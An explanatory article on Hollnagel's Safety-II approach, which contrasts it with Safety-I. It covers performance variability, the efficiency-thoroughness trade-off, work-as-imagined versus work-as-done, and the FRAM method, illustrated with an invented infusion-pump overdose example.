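# Safety-II: reliability as everyday adaptation, and what it means for automated safety systems

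## Two definitions of safety

Safety-II is an approach to safety that the Danish psychologist Erik Hollnagel set out in the early 2010s. Its central claim is that complex work usually turns out well because the people doing it keep adjusting to conditions nobody fully foresaw. On this view, safety managers should study and support those adjustments as well as count failures. Safety-I is Hollnagel's name for the older view, in which a system is safe when as few things as possible go wrong.

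Both views concern sociotechnical systems, in which people, an organisation and technology work together, as on a hospital ward or in an airline. A hazard is a state of such a system that can lead to a loss such as injury or death. Giving a patient the wrong drug creates a hazard even if the drug does no harm. Reliability is how consistently a system does its intended job, which is different from safety. In *Safety-III*, the MIT safety engineer Nancy Leveson (2026) gives the example of a gun, which fires as reliably in a crowded shopping mall as in an empty desert. Automation is the use of machines or programs for work that people would otherwise do.

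Official definitions of safety mostly describe the absence of risk or harm. *Resilience Engineering* (Hollnagel, 2016) gives several examples, including freedom from unacceptable risk (American National Standards Institute) and freedom from accidental injury (US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality). Safety-I follows the same approach, defining a system as safe when it produces as few accidents, incidents and near misses as possible. Under Safety-II, a system is safe when as many of its outcomes as possible are acceptable. Hollnagel also describes Safety-II as "the ability to succeed under varying conditions".

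The two definitions are nearly the same arithmetically. If a ward gives 10,000 doses of medicine and every dose goes either right or wrong, then fewer wrong doses means more right ones. Hollnagel accepts that both approaches aim to reduce unwanted outcomes. The differences that matter to him are that the phrase about varying conditions makes safety something people do rather than a score, and that safety managers look in different places depending on which definition they use.

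His usual example is an activity that fails once in every 10,000 times. Regulators require a report on the one failure, investigators look for its causes, and somebody enters it in a database. Almost nobody studies the 9,999 successes. No authority asks about them, and few methods exist for examining them.

The number illustrates a proportion and does not come from any particular industry. *From Safety-I to Safety-II* (Hollnagel, Wears and Braithwaite, 2015), a white paper on health care, puts the failure rate for hospital patients at a few percent, up to 10 percent, depending on how one counts. An earlier white paper with the same title, published in 2013 by EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organisation, uses airline figures. In 2012 there were 37.5 million flights and 75 accidents, or about one for every 500,000 flights.

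*Health Care*, a set of lecture slides by Hollnagel (2017), gives the example of hospital staff putting blood samples in tubes with the wrong patient's name on them. This happens about once in 2,000 samples, and an Australian report on the problem made 40 recommendations, twelve of them about equipment. Hollnagel adds that safety managers know the numerator (how often something failed) but usually not the denominator (how often it went well). Airlines are a partial exception because everybody counts flights, but a count of safe landings doesn't show how the crews and controllers achieved them.

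Safety-I measures safety by what goes wrong, so a perfect record contains no events, and a safety department has less to show for its budget the better it does.

### The comparison, row by row

Both white papers sum up the contrast in a table of five rows. In substance it runs:

| | Safety-I | Safety-II |
|---|---|---|
| What safety means | As little as possible goes wrong | As much as possible goes right |
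| Management principle | Respond when something happens or a risk looks unacceptable | Keep trying to anticipate developments and events |
| View of people | Mainly a liability or hazard | A resource that makes the system flexible and resilient |
| Accident investigation | Failures and malfunctions cause accidents; find the causes | Things happen in basically the same way whatever the outcome; learn how work usually goes right, then explain the exception |
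| Risk assessment | Estimate how likely adverse outcomes are | Find the conditions in which performance variability becomes hard or impossible to monitor and control |

In the last row, "performance variability" means the ordinary differences in how people do the same work from one occasion to the next. In both printed tables, the Safety-I cell in that row mistakenly repeats the text on accident investigation. The executive summaries show that it should be about estimating likelihood.

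The management principle is the least precise of the five rows. Hollnagel calls Safety-I reactive and its method "find and fix", which means looking for the failure, tracing its cause, then removing the cause or putting a barrier in its way. But the table also classes acting on an unacceptable risk as reactive, even though a manager who does this acts before anyone gets hurt. Leveson (2020), in *Safety III*, calls Safety-I a strawman partly because of problems like this.

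Safety-I treats people as the most variable component in the system and variation as a danger. The remedy is to reduce that variation through stricter procedures and training, or by replacing people with machines. Under Safety-II, the same variability lets the system cope when conditions differ from the plan, so a manager who suppresses it may lose good outcomes along with bad ones.

That worry rests on the row about accident investigation, which contains most of the theory. Hollnagel attributes to Safety-I a "hypothesis of different causes", which holds that accidents and successes come from separate processes. Safety-I depends on this hypothesis because it implies that an organisation can remove the causes of failure and leave everything else alone. But if the same everyday behaviour produces both failures and successes, removing the supposed cause of an accident may also remove something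 that prevents accidents on other days.

Suppose a nurse on a crowded shift skips a second identity check and gives a patient the wrong drug. A Safety-I investigator finds the skipped check and recommends that nurses never skip it. A Safety-II investigator first asks how often nurses skip it, what they gain by doing so, and what usually catches the mistake. The investigator might find that nurses skip the check every day to reach urgent patients sooner, and that they usually catch mistakes because they recognize the patient or the patient says something that reveals the error. The recommendation might then be to change staffing or the layout of the ward, but Safety-II also allows the investigator to recommend enforcing the check.

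In the version of the table from Hollnagel's 2014 book, which Leveson reproduces, the last row covers performance variability instead of risk assessment. Safety-I treats this variability as harmful and something to prevent as far as possible, while Safety-II treats it as inevitable but also useful, and something to monitor and manage.

Hollnagel and colleagues call the two views in the table complementary. They expect many existing practices to continue, and grant that most adverse events are simple enough, or close enough to simple, for familiar methods to deal with. They would add attention to work that goes well, and would put small, frequent events ahead of rare, severe ones. Some of their other claims are stronger. They write that nobody can manage safety by imposing constraints on normal work, which, taken literally, would rule out interlocks and compulsory checklists. EUROCONTROL's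 2013 white paper warned that solutions based only on Safety-I thinking "will" make things worse, where the 2015 white paper has "can". The moderate position is the fair one to judge them by, since both white papers state it outright and Hollnagel repeated it in 2016.

### The two assumptions behind Safety-I

Hollnagel ascribes two beliefs to Safety-I. One is that systems are decomposable, so people can understand a system by taking it apart and studying the pieces. This belief comes naturally to engineers, who build a CT scanner from parts and can take it apart into the same parts. According to the white papers, decomposition works to some extent for technology, but not for an organisation split into departments and roles, or for an event split into steps on a timeline.

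The other belief is that functioning is bimodal, meaning that each part either works or has failed. A valve opens or it doesn't.

Together the two assumptions make it possible to calculate. Suppose a cooling system has a pump and a backup pump, and each fails to start on 1 occasion in 100. An engineer can draw this as a fault tree, a diagram that traces an unwanted event back to the combinations of part failures that would produce it. The system loses cooling only if both pumps fail, and if the failures are independent the probability is

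1/100 × 1/100 = 1/10,000.

The engineer needs three things to get that answer: separate parts, a yes-or-no state for each, and a failure probability for each part on its own. Hollnagel (2010) lists these requirements in *Resilience Engineering*, a set of slides that predates the white papers. He adds that the sequence of events must be fixed in advance and that the influence of the surroundings must be limited and quantifiable.

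Unlike the pumps, two nurses, one preparing a dose and the other checking it, have no clear "failed" state. The second may check less closely because the first is known to be careful, and both will work differently at four in the morning with two colleagues off sick. An analyst can still assign each nurse an error rate of 1 in 100, but that figure averages over all these conditions, and multiplying the two rates treats the checks as independent when they are not. Engineers can correct for dependence between parts, but the complaint is that even the corrected number looks more exact than anyone's knowledge of the ward, which the white papers call "illusory precision".

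The claim in the Safety-II glossaries that human performance varies between better and worse "but never failing completely" is too strong. A driver who falls asleep, for example, has failed about as completely as a valve can. The narrower claim that most of what people do at work falls somewhere between working and failed is much easier to defend and is enough for the argument.

### Tractable and intractable systems

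How much harm the two assumptions do depends on the system. Hollnagel (2008), in *From protection to resilience*, calls a system tractable if it meets four conditions:

1. People know the principles by which it functions.
2. A description of it does not contain too many details.
3. Someone can produce that description fairly quickly.
4. The system does not change while they are producing it.

He regards the fourth as the most important. An intractable system changes faster than anyone can describe it, so its description is always incomplete.

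The case for Safety-II follows from this. If the description of a system is incomplete, procedures based on it will be incomplete too. People will meet situations that the procedures do not cover or cover wrongly, so work as its designers imagine it will differ from work as people do it. The people doing the work have to close that gap by doing the job a little differently from one time to the next. In an intractable system, therefore, the work cannot get done without performance variability.

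The same reasoning limits the case for Safety-II. Hollnagel and colleagues write that the need for adjustments will be small in "tractable and well-engineered systems", and they name aviation, mining, manufacturing and pharmaceutical production. Operators of these systems can also stop work, which hospitals often can't do. Airlines cancel flights in bad weather, and air traffic shut down in 2010 when the Icelandic volcano Eyjafjallajökull erupted. An emergency department with too few staff and a full waiting room has to keep treating people. Popular accounts of Safety-II tend to omit this limit, which makes the theory seem equally applicable to drug factories and emergency departments.

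Aviation is an odd item on the list, though. Two years earlier, EUROCONTROL had called air traffic management intractable and had credited the safe flights of 2012 to pilots, controllers and engineers adjusting their work to conditions. Hollnagel was the lead author of both white papers. In an interview, PSNet's *In Conversation With… Erik Hollnagel, PhD* (2019), he says that health care is more like air traffic management than like aviation, so he may have been distinguishing between flying one aircraft and managing the traffic of many. That would reconcile the two labels, but pilots would then belong to both the tractable and the intractable system. Neither white paper offers a way to measure tractability, so it is hard to predict how much adjustment a given system needs.

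### How the idea developed

Hollnagel dates the methods he groups under Safety-I to roughly 1965 to 1985, with a few forerunners such as fault tree analysis, which Hollnagel (2010) dates to 1961. The industrial plants of the 1970s were simple by later standards. They used little information technology, and their parts depended on one another only loosely. Europe also had less air traffic. EUROCONTROL reports that airport traffic in fifteen EU states rose from about 5 million movements a year in 1978 to 13.3 million in 2008.

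Over the same decades, accidents led people to consider more kinds of causes. The accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 convinced people that safeguarding the technology was not enough, and "human error" became the usual explanation. After the loss of the space shuttle Challenger and the Chernobyl disaster, both in 1986, people also began to cite organisational failure and safety culture. According to Hollnagel, even as the list of causes grew, people still assumed that something must have gone wrong beforehand and that enough evidence would reveal it.

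Resilience engineering, which studies how systems keep working through disturbance and surprise, started from dissatisfaction with that reasoning. Its first symposium met in Söderköping, Sweden, in 2004. Hollnagel, David Woods and Nancy Leveson, who now rejects Safety-II, edited the field's founding book, published in 2006.

By 2008 Hollnagel had worked out most of the contrast under other names. "Theory W" described a world in which designers foresee every contingency, procedures are complete and correct, and operators behave as they were trained to. In "Theory Z" people make up for design flaws, interpret procedures to fit the situation, and notice when something is going wrong. The names Safety-I and Safety-II appeared in print in 2013, in the EUROCONTROL white paper and in a journal article called "A Tale of Two Safeties". *Safety I and Safety II*, an explainer in the trade magazine Safety+Health,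 treats the article as the seminal text. Hollnagel's book *Safety-I and safety-II* (2014) extended the argument to nuclear power and process management. A year later he adapted the white paper for health care with Robert Wears, an emergency physician, and Jeffrey Braithwaite, who studies health systems.

Hollnagel has since moved beyond Safety-II, which his web page *Resilience Engineering* describes as "just another step on the road ahead". *Synesis* (Hollnagel, 2021) uses its title word to mean managing productivity, quality, safety and reliability together instead of in separate departments. *From Safety to Safely* (Hollnagel, 2026) shifts from the noun to the adverb, arguing that managing safety is a cost that at best avoids a loss, whereas managing a business safely can also earn money. The publisher's description gives aviation and mining as the prime examples. Other researchers still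 use the older pair of terms. *Rethinking learning from incidents in healthcare*, a 2026 paper, contrasts Safety-I with Safety-II to argue that hospitals reviewing an incident should also ask how the same care usually succeeds.

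## The everyday adjustments that keep work going

According to Hollnagel, an investigator who asks how the same care usually succeeds should look for adjustments, which are changes people make to the way they work to fit present conditions. For example, a nurse might start the medicine round at the far end of the ward because a doctor is busy with a patient at the near end. Performance variability is broader because it also includes differences that nobody chose, such as a nurse slowing down from fatigue towards the end of a night shift.

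Hollnagel and colleagues call adjustments a main reason for performance variability, so there may be others. *Principle 8. Performance Variability*, a short guide on the aviation safety site SKYbrary, describes the variability as "mostly deliberate" and tells organisations to separate the wanted kind from the unwanted. When advocates of Safety-II praise variability, they nearly always mean the deliberate part, so their arguments don't apply to variability caused by tiredness or distraction.

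### What adjustments are for

According to Hollnagel and colleagues, people make adjustments to create or maintain the conditions their work needs, to compensate for something missing (time, materials, information), and to avoid conditions they know cause trouble.

One example of creating conditions comes from heart surgery. Cook and Woods (1996), in *Adapting to new technology in the operating room*, watched anaesthetists use a new computerised patient-monitoring system. Before each operation, technicians plugged in the cables, labelled each channel, zeroed the pressure sensors, assigned the channels to a window with a fixed scale, and called up that window on the screen. Staff came to call the result the "normal" screen, although someone had to rebuild it every time. Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of ‘human factors’*, cite this setup routine as the workaround that let the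 team follow rapid changes in blood pressure.

Air traffic controllers at Frankfurt compensate for a lack of time. Hollnagel (2013), in *The ETTO Principle*, a set of lecture slides, compares the standard wording of one clearance with the wording controllers really use. They drop "identified", "cleared" and "approved", add a local greeting, and finish in about 3.0 seconds instead of 4.7. At peak times more than 50 aircraft arrive each hour, and each needs about 14 transmissions, which makes 700 transmissions an hour. If every one took 4.7 seconds, controllers would be talking for 55 minutes of each hour before any pilot had read an instruction back. At 3.0 seconds they would talk for 35. (Not every message is as long as this clearance, so Hollnagel assumes a saving of only one second each, which still comes to more than 11 minutes an hour.)

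*Human Performance Contributions to Safety in Commercial Aviation* (Holbrook, Stewart and colleagues, 2019) gives an example of avoidance from flight recorder data analysed for NASA. Airlines flag any flight that is still going too fast when it descends to 1,000 feet, because a fast approach is hard to finish safely. The NASA team trained a machine-learning program on 500 flagged and 500 unflagged flights to find patterns that tend to precede a flag. They then looked for unflagged flights on which such a pattern had appeared and gone away. On one of them, the crew had selected an unusually high speed, then reset it to a lower value. The nose rose slightly, the aircraft slowed, and the program's estimate of trouble dropped sharply. The recorder doesn't show why the crew acted, so "avoiding" is the researchers' interpretation.

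### Why adjustments are approximate

Hollnagel's efficiency-thoroughness trade-off (ETTO) is the claim that people and organisations nearly always have to divide limited resources between preparing an activity and carrying it out. Thoroughness is time to recognize the situation, choose what to do and plan it, and efficiency is time to do it. Besides time, Hounsgaard (2018) lists materials, money, staff, mental workload and fatigue as resources, and describes efficient work as using just enough of them for the result to be accepted.

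Suppose a nurse has ten minutes before the next task, and preparing and giving a drug takes seven. That leaves three minutes for reading the chart and thinking. Spending six minutes on the chart would make the nurse run out of time, but skipping it may lead to giving the wrong drug. The nurse cannot calculate the ideal number of minutes, because the calculation would use up some of the ten. Hollnagel calls every such trade-off approximate because the shortage of time or information that forces a person to adjust also prevents that person from finding the best adjustment, though a rough fit is usually good enough.

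People manage the trade-off with rules of thumb. Hollnagel's list includes "looks fine", "normally OK, no need to check" and the belief that someone else will check later. He gives the example of ground crews who push aircraft back from the gate. Each airline has its own procedure, but one crew serves many airlines, so crews often use a general procedure that roughly suits them all. Once, a tug driver got a thumbs-up and began to push while the pilots were still waiting for the order to release the parking brakes. The driver felt resistance and applied more power, and the nose gear collapsed.

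Hollnagel writes that making an efficiency-thoroughness trade-off (ETTO) "is never wrong in itself". This is true but weak if he means only that everybody has to make some trade-off. If he means that no particular trade-off is ever bad, he is wrong, since a surgeon with an hour to spare who doesn't check which leg to operate on has made a bad one even if the operation goes well. ETTO explains why people cut preparation short, but it doesn't specify how much preparation a manager should require. It is also hard to imagine an observation that would count against it, because almost any behaviour fits somewhere between thinking and doing.

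His point about blame is stronger. Employers expect people to be both efficient and thorough, but after an accident they decide that thoroughness should have come first, even though they may have praised the worker's speed a week earlier. *Perspectives on Human Error* describes how the search for a cause tends to stop at whoever was closest to the accident and could have acted differently.

### Work-as-imagined and work-as-done

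Work-as-imagined is the work as designers and managers suppose it is done and as procedures describe it, while work-as-done is how people actually do it. The two differ partly because there are so many instructions. Hollnagel cites a count, from a 2011 *BMJ* article, of about 75 guidelines and policies relevant to emergency surgery for a broken hip. Hollnagel and colleagues mention health systems with more than 2,000 policies formally in force, and guidelines of fifty pages or more for complaints as common as headache. Doctors who read guidelines of that length in full for each patient would have almost no time left for treatment.

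Distance from the work also makes managers' picture of it less accurate. They hear about it late and at second or third hand, so even a careful procedure describes the ward as it used to be. Hollnagel and Dekker add that everybody imagines work to some extent. Nurses imagine what managers do all day, and people's picture of their own work doesn't quite match what they do.

The term "work-as-imagined" is ambiguous, however, because the white paper on health care defines it as what managers and others believe "happens or should happen". Watching the work would correct a manager who believes that nurses always make the second identity check, but it would tell nothing new to a manager who already knows they skip it and wants them to stop. Hollnagel and Dekker, by contrast, write that work-as-done "represents what ought to have been imagined". That is sensible advice to designers, but as a general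 rule it would make whatever people do the standard for judging the procedure, even when the procedure is right.

An analysis of arrivals at American airports shows that the gap between procedure and practice can be large, and that little can be learned from its size. Published arrival routes set a path and a series of heights for the descent. Holbrook and colleagues report that Stewart and other researchers compared these routes with the tracks of more than 10 million flights into 32 airports. Only 12.4 percent of the flights complied fully, staying within a mile of the centre of the route and within 300 feet of the required heights.

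Pilots did not necessarily break the rules on the other 87.6 percent. A crew may have turned to avoid a storm, or a controller may have ordered the aircraft off the route. The NASA team says the reasons remain an open question. The figure shows that the published route is a poor description of how aircraft arrive, but it does not show whether deviating from the route made anyone safer.

### Error, violation and the slow acceptance of risk

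Three other words compete with "adjustment" as descriptions of the same behaviour, and each involves a different comparison.

An error is a failure measured against the person's own intentions. A nurse who means to pick up one vial and picks up another has made a slip, which can't be an adjustment because the nurse didn't intend the change. Errors of judgement are harder to separate from adjustments. If a nurse deliberately skips a check because they wrongly believe they recognise the patient, the decision is both an adjustment and a mistake.

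A violation is a knowing departure from a rule, while an adjustment fits the work to the conditions, so an act can be both, either or neither. The Frankfurt controllers adjust and also depart from the standard wording. Pilots at Barcelona adjust without breaking any rule. Before take-off they must check the rudder, ailerons and elevators by moving them through their full range, but they may choose when. Holbrook and colleagues located this check in the recordings of 980 departures. No crew did it before starting to taxi, and 48.8 percent did it at one right-angle turn, where pilots can probably see the runway and the queue and no longer need to think about the route. Another 19 percent did it at four other turns.

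Rules sometimes allow exceptions. American regulations let the pilot in command deviate from any of the flight rules as far as an in-flight emergency requires. Hollnagel and Dekker go further, citing several studies to support the view that breaking rules can be safer than following them, particularly in situations the rules weren't written for. That view is reasonable for an unforeseen emergency but a poor argument for ignoring a rule in routine work. Hollnagel and colleagues also ask readers not to interpret variability as "violations" or "non-compliance". This is good advice for an observer new to a hospital ward, but it becomes bad advice once the observer learns that there is a good reason for the rule.

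The slow acceptance of risk is harder to see because it takes place over months or years. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called it the normalization of deviance in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), her history of the decisions behind the loss of the space shuttle. Engineers had not expected hot gas to damage the rubber rings that sealed the joints in the shuttle's booster rockets. When they found damage after early flights, they analysed it and judged it tolerable, and the flights continued. Each safe return made the next sign of damage easier to accept. Vaughan found that the people involved had mostly followed NASA's rules. The "deviance" was in the behaviour of the joint, and the group gradually changed its idea of what counted as a warning.

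This suggests a rough test for telling an adjustment from a slipped standard. An adjustment is a response to current conditions, so it should stop when those conditions end. Nurses who skip the second identity check only on crowded shifts are adjusting. If they also skip it on quiet shifts, crowding no longer explains it, and the ward has in effect dropped the check without anyone deciding to. The test fails where the pressure is constant, as in many emergency departments, because an adjustment and a slipped standard look the same there.

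### One shortcut, 1,500 times

Hollnagel discusses a case from Herbert Heinrich's *Industrial Accident Prevention* (1931) that is somewhat hard to classify using these distinctions. A circular-saw operator lost a thumb while pushing a board past the blade by hand. His employer had provided a push stick and instructions to use it. He explained that he had always done the job by hand and had never been hurt. He had made similar cuts about twenty times a day for three months, more than 1,500 in total. Three of the seven steps in Hollnagel's breakdown of the task involve the stick, so leaving it out saved a good deal of handling.

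The last cut seems to have been the same act as the others in everything the operator decided. He had the same aim, method and knowledge. Something physical must have differed, perhaps a knot in the wood or a thumb slightly further forward, but he didn't choose that. He may also have grown careless and let his hand creep nearer the blade over the three months, which would make the later cuts more dangerous than the early ones. Nothing in the account indicates whether this happened.

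If it was the same act, then it was as dangerous on the first day as on the last. Suppose each cut carries the same chance *p* of an injury, independently of the others. The chance of getting through *n* cuts unhurt is then

(1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If the risk of injury is 1 in 1,500 per cut, an operator has about a 37 percent chance of making 1,500 cuts without injury. Even at 1 in 500, which at twenty cuts a day means an accident every 25 working days on average, about one operator in twenty would make 1,500 cuts without injury. A shorter injury-free record is even weaker evidence of safety. If a shortcut injures someone once in every hundred uses on average, about 37 percent of the people who use it a hundred times will not be injured.

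The case fits the Safety-II claim that the same behaviour produces both successes and failures. But if the outcome of the last cut can't show that the method was bad, then 1,500 good outcomes can't show that it was an intelligent adjustment. Judging the method requires other criteria, such as what it gains, how bad the worst result is, and whether anything would catch a mistake before it did harm. The saw and the radio are quite different by these criteria. A Frankfurt pilot reads the clearance back, so the controller can hear a misunderstanding and correct it, but the saw operator had no safeguard to keep the blade from their thumb.

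Holbrook and colleagues similarly criticise existing lists of good and bad pilot behaviour for tending to class an action as good because the flight ended well. Rejecting a take-off, for instance, can be safer or more dangerous than continuing, depending on the circumstances.

Landing from an unstabilized approach is a shortcut that is much harder to judge than the saw. On such an approach the aircraft is too fast, too high or otherwise outside the limits as it nears the runway, and airlines generally tell pilots to go around for another attempt. The *OUFPMS Report*, which a working group wrote for the US Federal Aviation Administration and the industry, found that crews went around in only 3 percent of such cases. In 87 percent they landed safely and within all limits, and in the remaining 10 percent they landed safely but exceeded some limit, for example by touching down slightly long.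 The landings can be read as skilled pilots correctly judging that they can still land, which fits Safety-II, or as an industry learning from its good luck that the rule doesn't matter, which fits Vaughan's account. The same report found that 98 percent of the go-arounds also exceeded some limit, often the maximum speed for the flaps, so following the rule carried risk too.

### What observers have counted

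The operating-room study is the closest of these to a direct record of people adjusting. Cook and Woods followed 22 heart and chest operations, recording step by step what the anaesthesia teams did with the new monitor. They found two kinds of adaptation. In "system tailoring", the staff changed the equipment's settings and layout to suit their work, as with the "normal" screen. In "task tailoring", they changed how they worked to suit the equipment. *Cognitive consequences of clumsy automation on high workload, high consequence human performance*, a related report on new computers in heart surgery, describes the same two responses. "Clumsy automation" is technology that adds to people's work when they are already busiest.

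The study covered only twenty-two operations with one new system, so it can't show how common such tailoring is elsewhere. But it describes in unusual detail how the tailoring happens, including work by staff that no designer had planned for. The new equipment also created the need for the adjustment, so better design might have made people's adaptability less necessary in this case.

The aviation data cover far more cases, but in much less detail. The most quoted figure, that crews deal with an aircraft malfunction on 20 percent of normal flights, comes from the FAA report, which drew on audits of 9,155 flights worldwide. NASA's team repeats the figure but did not measure it. In these Line Operations Safety Audits, trained observers ride in the cockpit and note threats, errors and how the crew handles them. The observers recorded bad weather as a threat on almost 60 percent of flights, and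 only one flight in ten went as the crew had planned it and entered it in the flight computer.

The FAA report says that malfunctions "were noted to be a threat" on 20 percent of flights. Holbrook and colleagues later used stronger wording, writing of malfunctions "requiring flight crew intervention". Even that doesn't establish that the pilots adapted. The FAA report explains that pilots regularly manage malfunctions with procedures and checklists written for the purpose, and that cases with no checklist, or with several failures at once, are rare. A crew that follows the right checklist is doing work-as-imagined. Some of the 20 percent is therefore evidence for good procedures, so the figure can't be used as a count of adjustments.

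Holbrook and colleagues studied these adjustments by interviewing 21 airline pilots and 12 air traffic controllers. The pilots described specific times they had changed speed to help another aircraft, asked for a different route, or listened for stress in other crews' voices. Nine of the controllers said that at least once a week they made traffic decisions that no policy or procedure explicitly specified, and seven of those nine did so at least daily. Ten of the twelve said they showed "resilient" performance at least once in every session at their position. That last answer is less reliable, because the researchers had opened the day with a presentation on resilience engineering, which probably encouraged it. The controllers also averaged 33 years' experience, so they were not typical. They said incident reports contain few such adjustments because adapting to routine disturbances was "what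 they get paid to do".

### What would have happened otherwise

None of these studies compares the same situation with and without the adjustment, so none can show that the adjustment made the work safer. *The Important Data You Don't See* (2024), an article from the Air Line Pilots Association, a pilots' union, shows how much this missing comparison matters. It reports that pilots intervened to keep flights safe more than 157,000 times for each accident to which human error contributed. Between 2007 and 2016 there were about 629,000 successful jet flights for every accident. Twenty percent of these is 125,800, and dividing that by 0.8, the share of accidents usually attributed to human error, gives 157,250.

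The arithmetic is correct, but it counts every malfunction as an accident that the pilots prevented. Let *q* be the fraction of flights with a malfunction that would have crashed if the crew had not intervened. Pilots then save 157,250 × *q* flights for each accident that human error helps to cause. If *q* is one in a thousand, that is about 157 flights, which is still a remarkable record. If *q* is one in a million, it is about one flight for every six such accidents. Nobody has measured *q*, and it surely differs enormously between a faulty sensor with two working spares and a double engine failure.

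The phrase "without the adjustment" is also ambiguous. The crew might have done nothing, followed the written procedure exactly, or coped some other way, and each alternative gives a different answer. The comparison is easier to imagine for the anaesthetists, because the alternative was the unmodified screen. Even so, Cook and Woods did not run operations both ways, and no hospital would have let them. Holbrook and colleagues recommend more observers, better reporting systems and closer analysis of flight data, which would describe more fully what people do but still not provide a comparison. Simulators could provide part of it if researchers gave many crews the same malfunction and told some of them to do only what is on the checklist.

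## How ordinary adjustments combine into success or accident

People adjust their work to conditions that include what others have just done, and most of those others were adjusting too. Hollnagel's account of accidents describes what happens when several of these adjustments combine.

In *The Functional Resonance Analysis Method*, Hollnagel (2018) starts from a principle he calls the equivalence of successes and failures. He explains that people do their work intending it to turn out well, but their adjustments are only approximate, so the result is occasionally unacceptable. He cites the physicist Ernst Mach, who wrote that knowledge and error come from the same mental sources.

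This principle has a weaker and a stronger reading. The weaker is that accidents come from the same kinds of behaviour as good results, so an investigator shouldn't expect to find unusually bad behaviour behind every bad outcome. The stronger is that a success and a failure have the same causes. Leveson rejects the stronger reading because if two results differ, something in their explanations must differ too. She is right, since even the saw operator's last cut must have differed physically from the others. Her objection doesn't apply to the weaker reading, which is enough to support Hollnagel's advice that investigators should learn how the work usually goes well.

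### Emergence

Hollnagel and colleagues call an outcome "resultant" if investigators can trace it back through a chain of causes to a failure, and "emergent" if nobody can explain it by breaking the system into parts and tracing causes through them. In an emergent outcome, each person's work typically varies too little to count as a failure, but the variations combine to produce a large effect.

Some of the conditions behind an emergent outcome may have lasted only a few hours. Examples include a nurse with a headache, a doctor whose daughter was getting married, and two departments arguing over resources. Investigators can only reconstruct such causes, not remove them, though managers may be able to control the circumstances that produced them.

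Leveson uses "emergent" differently, in the systems theory sense of a property that depends on how the parts interact. An engineer can find the weight of an aircraft by adding up the weights of its parts, but can't predict gridlock by studying one car. Gridlock still has causes, such as the number of lanes and how many people want to travel at the same hour, and Leveson can explain why it occurs on a Seattle highway every weekday.

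The headache supports her side of the argument, because a headache that made a nurse less attentive was a cause, even if nobody can discover it later. Hollnagel's description of emergent outcomes as "non-causal" is defensible if it means that no single failed part explains them. His claim also varies in scope. The white paper on health care applies emergence to a growing number of cases, whereas *The Four Basic Principles of the FRAM*, a page on the method's website, applies it to all failures and all normal performance, which is harder to defend.

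### An invented example

The Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM) is Hollnagel's method for describing how people's adjustments affect one another. ICAO (2024), guidance from the UN's aviation agency, dates FRAM's basic principles to 2004 and its full theory to a 2012 book. The name comes from physics, where small pushes at the right frequency can make an object swing widely. In FRAM, "functional resonance" is the noticeable variability that can appear when several approximate adjustments coincide. The analogy is loose because FRAM has no equivalent to calculating a resonant frequency.

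In this invented example, a patient on a ward needs 10 mg of a drug per hour through a drip. The infusion pump has a type of automated dose alert that *Exploring the Current Landscape of Intravenous Infusion Practices and Errors (ECLIPSE)* describes. The pump's software compares the programmed dose with limits stored in a "drug library". Nurses can override a soft limit but not a hard one. The ward's library lists the drug at only one strength, 1 mg per millilitre, with a hard limit of 15 mg per hour.

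Four people have made adjustments:

1. The pharmacist has run out of the usual bags and sends one containing 2 mg per millilitre, with a correct label, so that the patient doesn't go without.
2. Some months ago, the person who maintains the library removed a prompt asking nurses to confirm the strength. The hospital stocked only one strength, and nurses were dismissing the prompt unread.
3. The nurse enters 10 mg per hour without comparing the bag's label with the screen, because the two have always matched.
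4. A second nurse, with another patient waiting, checks the screen against the prescription but doesn't look at the bag.

The pump converts 10 mg per hour to 10 millilitres per hour. But 10 millilitres from this bag contain 20 mg, so the patient receives twice the prescribed dose. That is above the hard limit, yet no alert sounds because every figure in the software is within the limits. If any one of the four adjustments had been missing, somebody would probably have prevented the overdose.

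Real dose alerts have similar gaps. The ECLIPSE paper cites a hospital survey by Husch and colleagues that found 37 infusions running at the wrong rate and 14 with the wrong medication. They estimated that a stand-alone smart pump would have prevented only one of these errors. *Smart pumps improve medication safety but increase alert burden in neonatal care* reports that neonatal nurses ran 11 to 16 percent of infusions in a basic mode with no dose check. The nurses said the library didn't cover the variety of fluids they were using.

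### FRAM's four steps

**Describing the functions.** Analysts first list the functions, meaning everything that people, organisations or machines have to do for the work to succeed. They get this mainly by asking the people who do the work, so the model describes work-as-done. On the ward the functions include "to supply the bag", "to maintain the library", "to program the pump" and "to check the programming". Analysts then describe each function by up to six aspects:

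| Aspect | Meaning | For "to program the pump" |
|---|---|---|
| Input | What starts the function, or what it transforms | A bag ready at the bedside |
| Output | The result | A programmed pump |
| Precondition | What must be true before the function starts | A confirmed patient identity |
| Resource | What the function needs or uses up | The drug library and the nurse's attention |
| Control | What guides the function | The prescription and the ward's procedure |
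| Time | When the function happens, or how long it takes | A dose due at two o'clock |

Each of the other five aspects has to be the output of some other function, so analysts must ask where each one comes from. On the ward, the figure for the drug's strength comes from both the pharmacy's label and the library, and only a nurse who reads both connects them. Analysts could discover this before any patient was harmed.

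Analysts limit the model's size by studying the variability of "foreground" functions and treating "background" functions as constant. The library would normally go in the background, because nobody changes it during a single infusion. Analysts who left it there could easily miss the removed prompt, so the result depends heavily on their judgement.

**Describing the variability.** The simple version of this step rates each output on timing (too early, on time, too late or not at all) and precision (precise, acceptable or imprecise). "Acceptable" means the next person can use the output but has to adjust to it. The stronger bag arrives on time but is only acceptable, because the nurse has to enter it differently. An output may vary because of the function itself (a tired nurse), its surroundings (pressure from colleagues) or an earlier function. By default, analysts assume that people's work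 varies often and widely, that organisations change slowly but widely, and that machines hardly vary. The pump fits the assumption about machines, since its arithmetic is correct throughout.

**Tracing the couplings.** Two functions are coupled if the output of one is an aspect of the other. The model contains every potential coupling, and analysts then work out which are active on a particular occasion. On most days it doesn't matter whether the nurses read the label, because the bag matches the library. During the shortage, the pharmacist's change passes through both nurses' work undamped because neither reads the label.

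Some arithmetic shows why coincidence matters. Suppose that 1 infusion in 200 uses the stronger bag, and that each nurse leaves the label unread half the time. If these events are independent, all three occur together in

1/200 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/800

of infusions. Now suppose that half of all infusions take place on busy shifts, and that both nurses skip the label on those shifts and read it on the others. The figure rises to 1 in 400. If the stronger bags also arrive only on busy shifts, it rises to 1 in 200. The overdose has become four times as common, although each nurse skips the label exactly as often as before. FRAM doesn't produce numbers like these. Hollnagel describes it as more qualitative than quantitative, because there is no generally accepted way to express variability numerically.

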